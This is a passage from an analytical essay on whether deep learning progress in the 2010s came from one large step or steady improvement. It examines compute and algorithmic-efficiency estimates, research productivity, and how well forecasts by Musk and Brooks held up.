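This weakens Garfinkel's argument for the boom years. His inference works only if the compute and the progress belong to the same systems, but the ImageNet winners used only a tiny part of the compute growth he divided by. Returns on compute in image recognition were much better than the 300,000-fold figure implies. He partly anticipated this, writing in a note that the data covered only the best-funded projects and might show little about anyone else.

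Several other landmarks of the period also took little compute, and none needed a record amount. By OpenAI's estimates, Bahdanau's 2014 translation network took about three times as much compute as AlexNet, and the Transformer about 16 times as much. DeepMind's first Atari program used roughly 1/200 as much as AlexNet.

They did need chips that made such experiments quick, so the contribution of compute is hard to separate from that of ideas. A researcher who can train a network in a day will try far more designs than one who has to wait a month. In a 2016 project, Google had a program search for good network designs by training 12,800 of them, which took about 4,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet. The winning design would count as a better idea in any comparison of finished networks, even though finding it took so much computing power.

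At the other extreme, progress in Go depended heavily on computing power. AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself, and without enormous computing power to play them, it would have had almost nothing to learn from.

Epoch AI estimates that increases in scale account for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024. That leaves about a third for better methods, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given score. Most of that decade's large models came after 2018, so the estimate applies more to the years after the boom than to the boom itself.

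## Did the methods improve steadily or in a few large steps?

Researchers published many new deep learning methods in the six years after AlexNet. The table lists eight of the best known. They are evidence against Lee's 2018 claim that deep learning was AI's only breakthrough, because if it was, its methods should have changed in only minor ways over that period.

| Year | Method | Problem | Solution |
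|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Dropout | Large networks memorised their training examples | Switch off random units at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others |
| 2013 | Deep reinforcement learning | A game gives a score, but no right answer for each move | Train a network to predict the future score of each move, using a shuffled store of past play |
| 2014 | Generative adversarial networks | No simple formula tells whether an invented picture looks real | Train one network to make pictures and another to tell them from real ones |
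| 2014 | Attention | A sentence of any length had to fit a fixed-size summary | Look back at the original words |
| 2014 | Adam | One step size rarely suits every weight | Give each weight its own step size, based on its recent training signals |
| 2015 | Batch normalisation | Values inside the network kept changing scale during training, which slowed learning | Rescale each unit's values to a standard average and spread |
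| 2015 | Residual networks | Past a certain depth, extra layers raised even the training error | Add shortcuts around groups of layers, so that each group only learns a correction |
| 2017 | Transformer | LSTMs read one word at a time, so they trained slowly and handled distant words badly | Connect all the words directly through attention |

Lee could fairly describe all eight methods as refinements of one technique, because they all work in layered networks that learn by backpropagation. Dropout, Adam, batch normalisation and residual networks fit that description best, because they made existing kinds of network easier to train. Generative adversarial networks and deep reinforcement learning fit it less well, because they let networks generate images and choose actions, tasks for which nobody had a list of right answers to learn from.

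The methods also built on one another. The Transformer relies on attention, has shortcut connections like those in a residual network, and rescales its values with a close relative of batch normalisation. Its developers trained it with Adam and dropout. Treating the Transformer as a single step in 2017 therefore credits that step with several years of earlier work.

How many steps count as large is mostly a matter of taste, so it is more useful to ask how much computing the new methods saved and whether the savings came gradually or all at once.

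### Matching AlexNet with less computing

A method is more algorithmically efficient if it needs less training compute to reach a given level of performance. If a new network matches an old one's score with half the training operations, efficiency has doubled. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this measure to image recognition. They took public versions of networks from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet, and counted the operations this took.

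By 2019 the job took 44 times less compute than in 2012, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Over the same period, chips improving at the traditional pace of Moore's Law would have cut the cost only 11-fold. The table shows the networks that set a new record for efficiency.

| Network | Year | Saving over AlexNet | Saving over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3-fold | 4.3-fold |
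| MobileNet | 2017 | 11-fold | 2.6-fold |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 21-fold | 1.9-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25-fold | 1.2-fold |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44-fold | 1.8-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, GoogLeNet contributed about 39% of the total improvement and the other four networks contributed the rest. Image recognition methods therefore improved through several moderate steps, not one large one, but five records in seven years are too few to show that the pace was regular.

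Residual networks reached scores that AlexNet could not, but they are missing from this list because the test measures only how efficiently a network matches AlexNet's score. No network beat GoogLeNet on that measure between 2014 and 2017, even though the winning error on ImageNet more than halved between 2014 and 2016. Residual networks did contribute to later efficiency gains, since ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both use residual connections.

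Hernandez and Brown credited the 44-fold saving to batch normalisation, residual connections, networks with fewer connections, better choices of network size, and computer searches for good designs, but they could not determine exactly how much each contributed. The original batch normalisation paper had reported a 14-fold cut in the compute needed to match an earlier network. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, the network did not learn at all.

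The saving was clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain because the 44-fold figure also depends on details of the training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the pictures, and stopping there would have reduced the saving to 30-fold. Changing the size of the training steps more smoothly often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient, with little effect on their final scores.

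More importantly for the single-step view, this method cannot measure AlexNet's own contribution, because it starts with AlexNet and measures how much less compute later methods needed to match it. *AI and Efficiency*, OpenAI's summary of Hernandez and Brown's research there, says that new capabilities probably involve more conceptual progress than later reductions in compute do. The 44-fold reduction after AlexNet is therefore compatible with a very large step in 2012. But the methods kept improving after 2012, which they would not have done if AlexNet had used up most of what deep learning had to offer.

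Translation improved faster. In 2017 the Transformer matched the score of a 2014 LSTM network with 61 times less compute, so efficiency doubled about every six months. It matched Google's 2016 system, which also used LSTMs but already had attention, with 9 times less compute. Part of the 61-fold gain therefore seems to have come before the Transformer, but dividing 61 by 9 wouldn't show how much, because the two comparisons use different target scores.

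### 22,000-fold in language models

Retraining old designs is harder for language models, because some of the modern ones are so large. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, each tested on how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or a standard collection called Penn Treebank. They then fitted a scaling law with an extra term for time. In simplified form, it is:

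L = (A/N^a)·e^(−pt) + (B/D^b)·e^(−qt)

L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the amount of training text and t the time in years. A, B, a and b are constants. The rates p and q describe how quickly better methods reduce the loss for a fixed model size and amount of text.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At about that pace, the total saving from 2014 to 2023 would be 22,000-fold. They called this a naive extrapolation, and they did not observe a saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

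The estimate provides little evidence about whether progress was steady, because its formula keeps the rates p and q the same every year. Several large inventions and hundreds of small ones could produce the same average. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, allowing one change at a time. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, but only slightly faster after the other dates. They did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. Their data were too limited to rule out a smaller one, and one of the five dates could stand out by chance.

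They also estimated that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold compared with other designs, with a wide range of 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold total, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. If this is right, the Transformer was the largest improvement in a fairly steady series. But their formula assumes that its advantage is almost the same at every model size, and most of the later disagreement is about that assumption.

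### Taking the improvements out again

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold saving by experiment. In each of their first tests, called ablations, they took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, put back the older version of one part, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

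Most of the individual changes had small effects. Rescaling values before each block of the network instead of after it cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of marking word order cut it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer rule for calculating each unit's output by a factor of 1.17. Different schedules for shrinking the training steps changed the result by less than 5%. Adam needed somewhat more than half as much computing as the older method of adjusting weights when the older method's settings were carefully chosen.

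The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four of these changes predicts a saving of about 3.5-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T Ford's engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution. The same problem makes it risky to multiply together the gains that inventors report for their own methods. Gundlach and colleagues found that these reported gains were usually higher than those in later comparisons by other people.

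Dropout hurt performance in these experiments. An LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without it and 6.5 with it. AlexNet was trained on the same pictures many times and could have memorised them, but a small model trained on huge amounts of web text has little chance to do so. An invention that is important when data are scarce can therefore be useless a few years later.

Changing from an LSTM to a modern Transformer reduced the computing needed only 7.9-fold at this small scale. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research for three improvements they had not tested. Better training text might reduce it threefold, better ways of splitting text into pieces 1.6-fold, and mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each word, twofold. Multiplied together, all these savings come to about 76-fold, hundreds of times less than 22,000-fold.

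### An advantage that grows with compute

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. The models ranged from 1.6 million weights up to about 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. They fitted a scaling law to each design, with a minimum loss of 1.9. A larger exponent in this law means faster gains from extra compute.

| Design | Exponent |
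|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer in the style of 2017 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer raised the exponent by 0.022, while the later changes to the Transformer that were tested raised it by only 0.004. Even a small difference in the exponent has a larger effect as compute grows. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a modern Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's therefore grows in proportion to C^0.28, nearly doubling each time C rises tenfold.

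The estimated saving from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations (roughly the trend for notable models in 2023), is 352-fold less compute. The other improvement whose benefit grew with scale was a better split of compute between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model about 5.4 times larger and the training text 1.9 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that the two should grow at more similar rates, with the model about 2.8 times larger and the text 3.5 times longer. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the newer rule reduces the compute needed 3.7-fold at 2023 scale.

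| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better split between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Together these give a saving of about 3,360-fold, and two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The first version of the paper, in November 2025, put the total at 6,930-fold, but a 2026 revision lowered it. The better split came four years after the boom and partly corrected advice that was only two years old, so it should hardly count as an advance on the methods of 2018. On this account, the boom years produced one very large step in language, the Transformer, and many small ones.

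### Exponential by one comparison, zero by another

An advantage that grows with compute can make a single invention look like continuous progress. Suppose a standard Transformer starts out 10 times as efficient as an LSTM, and this advantage doubles whenever compute rises tenfold. A laboratory then finds a design that always needs half as much compute as a standard Transformer. If the laboratory invents nothing more but uses ten times more compute each year, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM still doubles every year.

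| Year | Compute | Saving compared with an LSTM | Saving compared with a standard Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10 | 40-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 100 | 80-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 | 1,000 | 160-fold | 2-fold |

Algorithmic efficiency would double every year if measured against the LSTM, but would not improve after year 0 if measured against the standard Transformer. Both results would be right, although nobody has invented anything in the meantime. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example from their own fits, in which the same series of models improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to standard Transformers.

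The saving in the third column is still real, since a laboratory that used LSTMs in year 3 would need 160 times as much compute. But an exponential curve of this kind is poor evidence that researchers keep finding new methods, and it would flatten if compute stopped growing. A one-off step in methods, combined with exponential growth in spending, can therefore look like exponential progress in methods.

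Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, calculates how much this matters, using figures from the first version of the paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, doubling about every seven months. If compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM, so progress after that would have been much slower.

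### How far the small experiments can be trusted

The result depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, while the 352-fold figure applies to models trained with more than 100,000 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger. Even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 operations, the total saving ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The upper end is higher than Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold.

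The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published guidance for LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the models in this test read only 128 word pieces at a time, and Transformers may have a larger advantage on long passages.

It is also unclear how far the result applies outside language models. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Droppo and Elibol that Transformers also gained more from scale than LSTMs in speech processing. Bansal and colleagues found little such difference in translation, but they compared Transformers with designs that were only partly LSTM. For images, the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell through a more even series of improvements.

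Ho, whose 22,000-fold estimate started the dispute, reviewed the evidence in 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He accepts that growing advantages probably explain much of the measured saving, but he calls the extrapolation heroic and doesn't want to rely too much on one paper. He also accepts a criticism of his own formula, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could seriously distort the estimate, and that the true rate of improvement may be as much as nine times slower.

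Ho's best guess for current progress is nevertheless a tenfold saving every year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. That guess also covers newer kinds of training, such as teaching models to reason step by step, so it should not be applied to the boom years. Newer estimates haven't settled whether savings grow with scale, either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports savings of about four- to fivefold a year among Meta's first two families of LLaMA models, but it assumes the same saving at every scale because there is too little data to test alternatives. Even estimates that agree closely may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this is true of three halving times of between six and eight months, one of which describes the cost of running a model rather than training it.

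### Better data and better timing

Ho thinks better training data may explain as much of the progress as better algorithms do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years. At 10^19 operations, six years of better designs reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7, and six years of better text reduced it by a factor of 12. Designs therefore improved by only about 24% a year after the Transformer was established, compared with 51% a year for text.

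This experiment supports the view that methods improved slowly between large steps, but it may understate the value of the later designs. Patel and Han used small models, and they point out that many improvements since 2019 were meant to keep very large training runs from failing, which doesn't help in a small run. Careful selection of text may also matter less for large models, which can learn from poorer material, so testing small models could make the designs look less important by comparison.

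*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that better methods played only a modest role in the most capable models, where most of the gains came from compute. It finds that technical progress had its largest effects on less capable models, which came to need much less compute to train. This appears to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion that the biggest laboratories gain most from new algorithms. Both findings can be right if smaller developers benefit from things other than design, such as training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which Ho notes has cut training compute by a factor of 30 to 40 in one case.

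There may also have been more large steps than Gundlach and colleagues counted. They assumed that mixture of experts gives a constant twofold saving, but Forethought cites two studies in which its advantage grows with compute. The advantage is estimated at 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. These estimates differ widely, but either would add another sizeable step.

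Forethought argues that more compute makes such steps easier to find, so their timing may not be luck. An invention that saves little in a small experiment is easy to overlook, but if its advantage grows with compute, even a clumsy version will eventually beat a well-tuned older method. Forethought says that by 2026 even a badly built Transformer would have been an obvious improvement on an LSTM, so somebody would probably have found it by then. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the related suggestion that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing.

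If that is right, breakthroughs in AI are less isolated than Brooks thought, and rising spending makes the next one more likely as well as more valuable. The Transformer fits this account reasonably well, since Google designed it to make better use of chips that do many calculations at once. But one example is weak support for a general rule, and nobody can count the inventions that would have worked at large scale but were abandoned because they failed at a small one.

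## Did the research field itself speed up?

The number of people looking for better methods also grew quickly during the boom, and that alone could have produced more results each year. In that case, progress could stay fast only while the field kept growing. But if discoveries became easier, deep learning sped up research itself.

### Papers, people and money

The most convenient record is arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before formal publication. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) analysed 143,000 papers from four of its AI categories and found that the monthly number doubled about every 23 months. At that rate, output grew about 18-fold between 2010 and 2018.

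*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) used a wider definition that included papers applying AI to other subjects. Of the AI papers posted by August 2020, 94% were posted after 2012, which is about what a doubling time of just under two years would produce. By the first half of 2020, AI papers made up a fifth of all new papers on the site.

Some conference figures show similar growth. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that ICLR, a leading conference on deep learning, accepted 198 papers in 2017 and about nineteen times as many in 2025, again a doubling time of just under two years. But across the five conferences it covers, growth was moderate until 2021 and fastest after 2022, well after the 2010s boom.

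Klinger and his co-authors found that companies accounted for about 10% of institutions' contributions to AI papers, ten times their share in other subjects, and that their share in AI had almost doubled in a decade. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho describes companies hiring thousands of people at very high salaries, spending billions of dollars on pay and billions more on computing.

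### Did AI papers double every two years for thirty years?

The UK Government's *Rapid Technology Assessment: Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from January 2023, says that the number of AI research publications grew exponentially for 30 years, doubling roughly every two years. That would be 15 doublings, or about 33,000-fold growth.

It is very hard to believe that the whole field's output doubled every two years from 1993 to 2023. At that rate, even 100 AI papers in 1993 would have grown to about 3.3 million in 2023, while Donoho estimates that all clinical medical research produces about one million papers a year. AI was also nearly forty years old in 1993, so 100 papers is probably too low a starting figure.

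Growth on this scale is more plausible on arXiv, because the site was new in the early 1990s and AI researchers had barely begun to use it. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) reports that AI papers there increased roughly tenfold every six years between 1993 and 2019, or doubled about every 22 months. However, it also gives fewer than 30 papers a year at the start and more than 10,000 at the end, which is consistent with a doubling time as long as three years.

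Over thirty years, doubling every three years gives only about 1,000-fold growth, far less than doubling every two years. A two-year doubling time describes arXiv's growth in the 2010s fairly well, but it may not hold for earlier decades. Some of the early growth also came from researchers starting to use arXiv.

### Progress per researcher

More papers do not necessarily mean more progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separate the two with a simple equation:

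growth rate of results = research productivity × number of researchers

If the number of researchers multiplies while results keep growing at the same rate, each researcher must be contributing less. In the best-known example, Moore's Law, Bloom and colleagues calculate that keeping up the usual doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Productivity in this sense has halved roughly once a decade, even though the curve for chips looked like steady exponential growth.

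This depends on counting progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Doubling the components on a chip from one thousand adds a thousand, while doubling them from one billion adds a billion, so the number of components each researcher contributes has risen enormously. Guzey, who reviewed the paper in detail, notes that its main evidence comes from case studies of three narrow areas. The test can still be useful despite these objections, but applying it to AI requires figures specific to AI.

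The table below gives a rough version for ImageNet, assuming that the number of AI papers doubled every 23 months. Progress here is the yearly fall in the logarithm of the winning entry's error rate.

| Year | AI papers (2011 = 1) | Progress on ImageNet (2011 = 1) | Progress per paper (2011 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2012 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 2013 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 2014 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
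| 2015 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| 2016 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 2017 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Progress per paper jumped in 2012, stayed at about twice its 2011 level for three years, and then fell well below the 2011 level. This pattern looks much more like a single step than the error rates do. Total progress was still two to three times as fast in 2016 and 2017 as in 2011, but there were six to nine times as many papers.

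These numbers are crude. The 2011 baseline is a single change between two contests, and most AI papers had nothing to do with ImageNet. Some of the decline also comes from duplicated work, since several teams reached almost the same error in 2016. But speech recognition shows a similar decline. The error rate on Switchboard fell slightly faster after 2015 than before, while the number of papers roughly tripled between the middle of the earlier period and the middle of the later one, so the improvement per paper more than halved.

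### Chollet's linear progress

François Chollet thinks this pattern is normal in science. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he argues that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists and engineers grows exponentially and each generation can build on earlier results. He says a self-improving AI would soon stagnate unless it had exponentially growing computing power, and even then its progress might only be linear.

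One simple formula gives this result. Let K be all the research done so far, and let the level of progress P be:

P = c · ln K

Each doubling of K then adds the same amount to P, so if K doubles every 23 months, P rises in a straight line. The line stays straight only while the output of papers keeps growing. With a 23-month doubling time, all the papers ever written amount to only about 2.8 years of output at the current rate. If output then stopped growing, the next doubling of K would take 2.8 years, the one after that 5.5, and the next 11, so progress would keep slowing even though output hadn't fallen.

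Chollet's explanation is that research has bottlenecks. In the AI Podcast Clips interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says that improving one part of a system suddenly makes another the bottleneck. He treats the rising number of papers as a measure of the resources science consumes, because it depends on how many people are working. That is a good reason not to use the 23-month doubling time as evidence of exponential progress in AI.

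He made the same case in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the essay's conclusion that self-improving systems tend in practice to show "linear or sigmoidal improvement", meaning progress that follows a straight line or an S-curve. The essay drew several replies in December 2017 and later.

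Crivello answers that civilisation has already gone exponential. In the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a commenter objects that Chollet's remark that computers are only incrementally more useful than in 1992 is subjective, and that computer performance did grow exponentially on many measures. People may value each further gain less, so exponential improvement feels linear. The commenter accepts the argument about bottlenecks, including the difficulty of getting more people to work together.

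In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky asks instead how the power of a thinking system scales with more resources and further optimisation. This is more useful than asking whether science in general is linear, because the answer is measurable and can differ between fields.

For deep learning, later measurements mostly support Chollet's view. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites a 2022 finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance. The ImageNet results also fit reasonably well, since the yearly percentage drop in errors did not keep growing while papers and computing power multiplied.

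But Chollet's argument does not support the single-step view, because it implies that progress continues at a steady pace for as long as somebody pays for exponential growth in resources. It also allows for a new method that raises c, the gain from each doubling of effort. Economists have suggested that deep learning could raise c for many sciences at once.

### A new method of invention?

Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern argued in 2018 that deep learning was an "invention in the methods of invention", a tool that helps people discover other things. Unlike a single better drug, a better way of finding drugs could speed up the search for all of them, raising the rate of discovery for as long as it kept working. They saw support for this in the growth of papers and patents and in the spread of deep learning to fields outside computer science.

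Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, tested a related idea, that deep learning is a general-purpose technology like the steam engine or the electric motor. Such a technology improves quickly, spreads to many industries and leads to further inventions there. They used software that groups words which often occur together to pick out about 15,000 deep learning papers from more than 130,000 papers on arXiv, nearly all in computer science, and looked for three signs:

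- Rapid growth: deep learning's share of the papers rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards.
- Spread: its share rose in virtually all of the 35 largest computer science subjects, and most of all in those that use pictures or other unstructured data.
- Influence: in most subjects, deep learning papers made up a larger share of the most-cited quarter of papers than of papers in general.

Deep learning passed all three tests, but the tests do not show that it made discovery faster. Citations measure attention, as Klinger and his co-authors acknowledge, and when a field is growing fast, more later papers can cite each paper. A technique that gave each subject one large gain and then stopped improving would also grow, spread and attract citations. Lee compares a single breakthrough to electricity, which is the standard example of a general-purpose technology.

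The comparison with electricity also suggests that a single invention can keep producing gains for decades. American factories began to benefit fully from electric power only after they reorganised their layouts around small motors, long after electricity arrived. If deep learning follows the same pattern, its slow spread through the economy could look like continuing technical progress.

Other sciences took up AI faster in these years. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) finds that the growth rate of AI papers rose in every discipline it studied when deep learning replaced earlier machine learning, and rose again with generative AI. This is a break in the trend of AI use. Only evidence of more or better discoveries per researcher would show that AI also changed the rate of invention, and the ImageNet figures suggest that any such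 increase within AI research wore off within a few years.

### Donoho's rival explanation

Donoho agrees that research sped up, and writes of a "rupture" in machine learning performance between the 2000s and the 2010s, but he thinks most people credit the wrong cause. He attributes the acceleration to three practices that matured together: sharing data, sharing code, and competing on public challenges with an agreed score.

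Sharing data lets everyone work on the same problem. Sharing code lets a researcher rerun another team's experiment within minutes and start changing it. A public score shows at once whether the change helped, and gives other researchers a reason to copy the change or try to beat the score. Donoho argues that all three are necessary. The $1 million Netflix Challenge of 2009, for example, had shared data and a score, but competitors could not freely build on one another's code.

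On this account, deep learning was replaceable. Donoho says that without AlexNet in 2012 or the Transformer in 2017, the same practices could still have produced many striking improvements using other methods. He points to contests from the 1980s onwards in which recognition of speech, faces and fingerprints went from poor to human-level without deep learning. He also says researchers have since found a quite different design that could have matched AlexNet's result.

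The account explains well why progress after 2012 came from so many teams and why good ideas such as the residual network spread so fast, but it explains the jumps less well. The ImageNet contest already had shared data and a public score in 2011, but its jump came in 2012, when one team used a different method. DeepMind also made the largest jump of the period, in Go, without working in the open.

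Donoho's own example of protein folding also fits his argument poorly. Researchers have competed since 1994 to predict the shapes of proteins, and he says their contest followed all three practices rigorously. Results improved gradually for most of that time, then jumped when machine learning researchers arrived with new ideas. The practices seem to have supported the steady progress, but the jump came from the new technique. His evidence from the older contests is also mixed, because some of them let competitors keep their methods secret.

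The later design that could have matched AlexNet is weak evidence as well, because its inventors knew what score was possible and had years of further research to use. A more modest version of Donoho's argument is more convincing. Open data, code and contests probably did not cause the step in 2012, but they helped thousands of people build on it quickly. They would also help with whatever technique came next, so they are a reason to expect progress to remain faster than before even if deep learning stopped improving.

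### One technique, many subjects

Later progress would depend partly on whether anyone was still working on alternatives to deep learning. Krenn and colleagues built a network of about 64,000 concepts from AI papers, linking two concepts whenever a title or abstract mentioned both. The most connected concept was "decision tree" in 1994 and "logic program" in 2000. "Neural network" took the lead in 2015. A growing share of the links involved a few central concepts.

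Krenn and colleagues suggest that the field was concentrating on a few methods such as deep learning, or that researchers had started using more consistent terms. The boom cannot fully explain why the links became more concentrated, because this was already happening in the early 2000s.

In a 2020 study, Klinger and colleagues sorted AI papers into several hundred topics and found that the variety of topics rose strongly after 2012, then stopped rising from about 2017. Many of these topics are uses of AI, such as reading medical scans or driving cars, so variety can rise even while more researchers use the same technique. Topics linked to older, symbolic AI became less prominent over the period. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than other research and focused more on deep learning.

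This gives some support to Marcus's worry that deep learning's success would delay the search for a successor. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which each researcher has strong incentives to work on the leading technology, even though everyone would be better off if some kept working on alternatives, as some once did with neural networks.

Research on a topic can grow even as its share of the field shrinks. If the share of papers on symbolic methods had halved between 2010 and 2018 while the field grew 18-fold, the number of those papers would still have grown ninefold. It is also sensible for researchers to concentrate on a technique while it is still producing results, so their concentration does not show that the technique was close to its limit.

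It is more informative that the variety of topics stopped growing in 2017, just as ImageNet progress slowed. If much of the boom came from deep learning reaching one subject after another, the gains should shrink as fewer new subjects remain, and progress after 2017 would have to come from doing better in subjects that deep learning had already reached.

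## Whose predictions held up after 2018?

The variety of topics in AI papers stopped growing around 2017, but the largest gains of the next eight years came in language, where deep learning was already in use. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) were large language models, which are Transformers trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a descendant of GPT-3. In 2024 laboratories began to release reasoning models, which have extra training to work through a problem step by step before they answer. Agents followed in 2025 and 2026. These are language models that use software tools and can keep working on a task for hours. So far they have been most useful for programming.

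Most people who made forecasts during the boom never said what would prove them wrong, so scoring their forecasts takes some judgement. The main exception is Brooks, who attached dates to his.

### Musk's early dates

In November 2014, Musk warned that something "seriously dangerous" could happen within five years, or ten at most. By November 2024, nothing that clearly fits that description had happened. But he spoke only of a risk, which can be real even if nothing happens, so his forecast is too vague to be proved wrong. He also deserves some credit for looking beyond narrow AI. By 2024, a single language model could translate, write programs and answer exam questions, which no program in 2014 came close to doing.

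His later forecasts are easier to check. In 2015 he said a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018, according to Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*. In April 2019 he promised a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. Brooks and Lee agreed on Twitter to eat every one on the road at the end of that year, and Brooks (2021) reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* that there were none.

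In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, a forecast Marcus quotes in *Review of past predictions*. According to METR's figures from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models available at the end of 2025, had about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person four or five hours. That would have astonished most people in 2018, but it falls well short of Musk's forecast.

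Brooks sensibly judges forecasts that come true late by whether they were justified when made. In *AI*, a column for an engineering magazine, Brooks (1988) mocked a Stanford professor who had predicted in 1962 that people would soon talk to neural networks in English instead of programming computers. When he republished the column in 2025, Brooks conceded that the professor had been "directionally right" and that he himself had overstated the professor's claim. He still thought the prediction had been unwarranted when it was made, because fulfilling it took decades of work by thousands of researchers. Musk's 2014 claim deserves much the same verdict. AI did become far more general, but he gave no reason for expecting this on his dates.

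### Brooks grades himself

On 1 January 2018 Brooks posted dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050. The table lists most of his AI and robotics predictions that have come due, with his own verdicts. The verdicts come from his yearly scorecards and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 post in which he settled every remaining prediction dated before 2030.

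| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Academics start to discuss the limits of deep learning | by 2017 | happened |
| The technical press reports those limits | by 2018 | happened |
| The popular press starts to run stories that the era of deep learning is over | by 2020 | happened |
| Investors want more from a company than "X + Deep Learning" | not before 2021 | too pessimistic: many had learned this sooner |
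| People generally agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | happened in 2023: large language models |
| A chatbot keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | demonstration not before 2023, in use by 2025 | too optimistic: only half has happened |
| A robot carries a package from the van into the house | demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | right, with no demonstration yet |
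| A robot helps elderly people physically with several tasks | not before 2028 | right |

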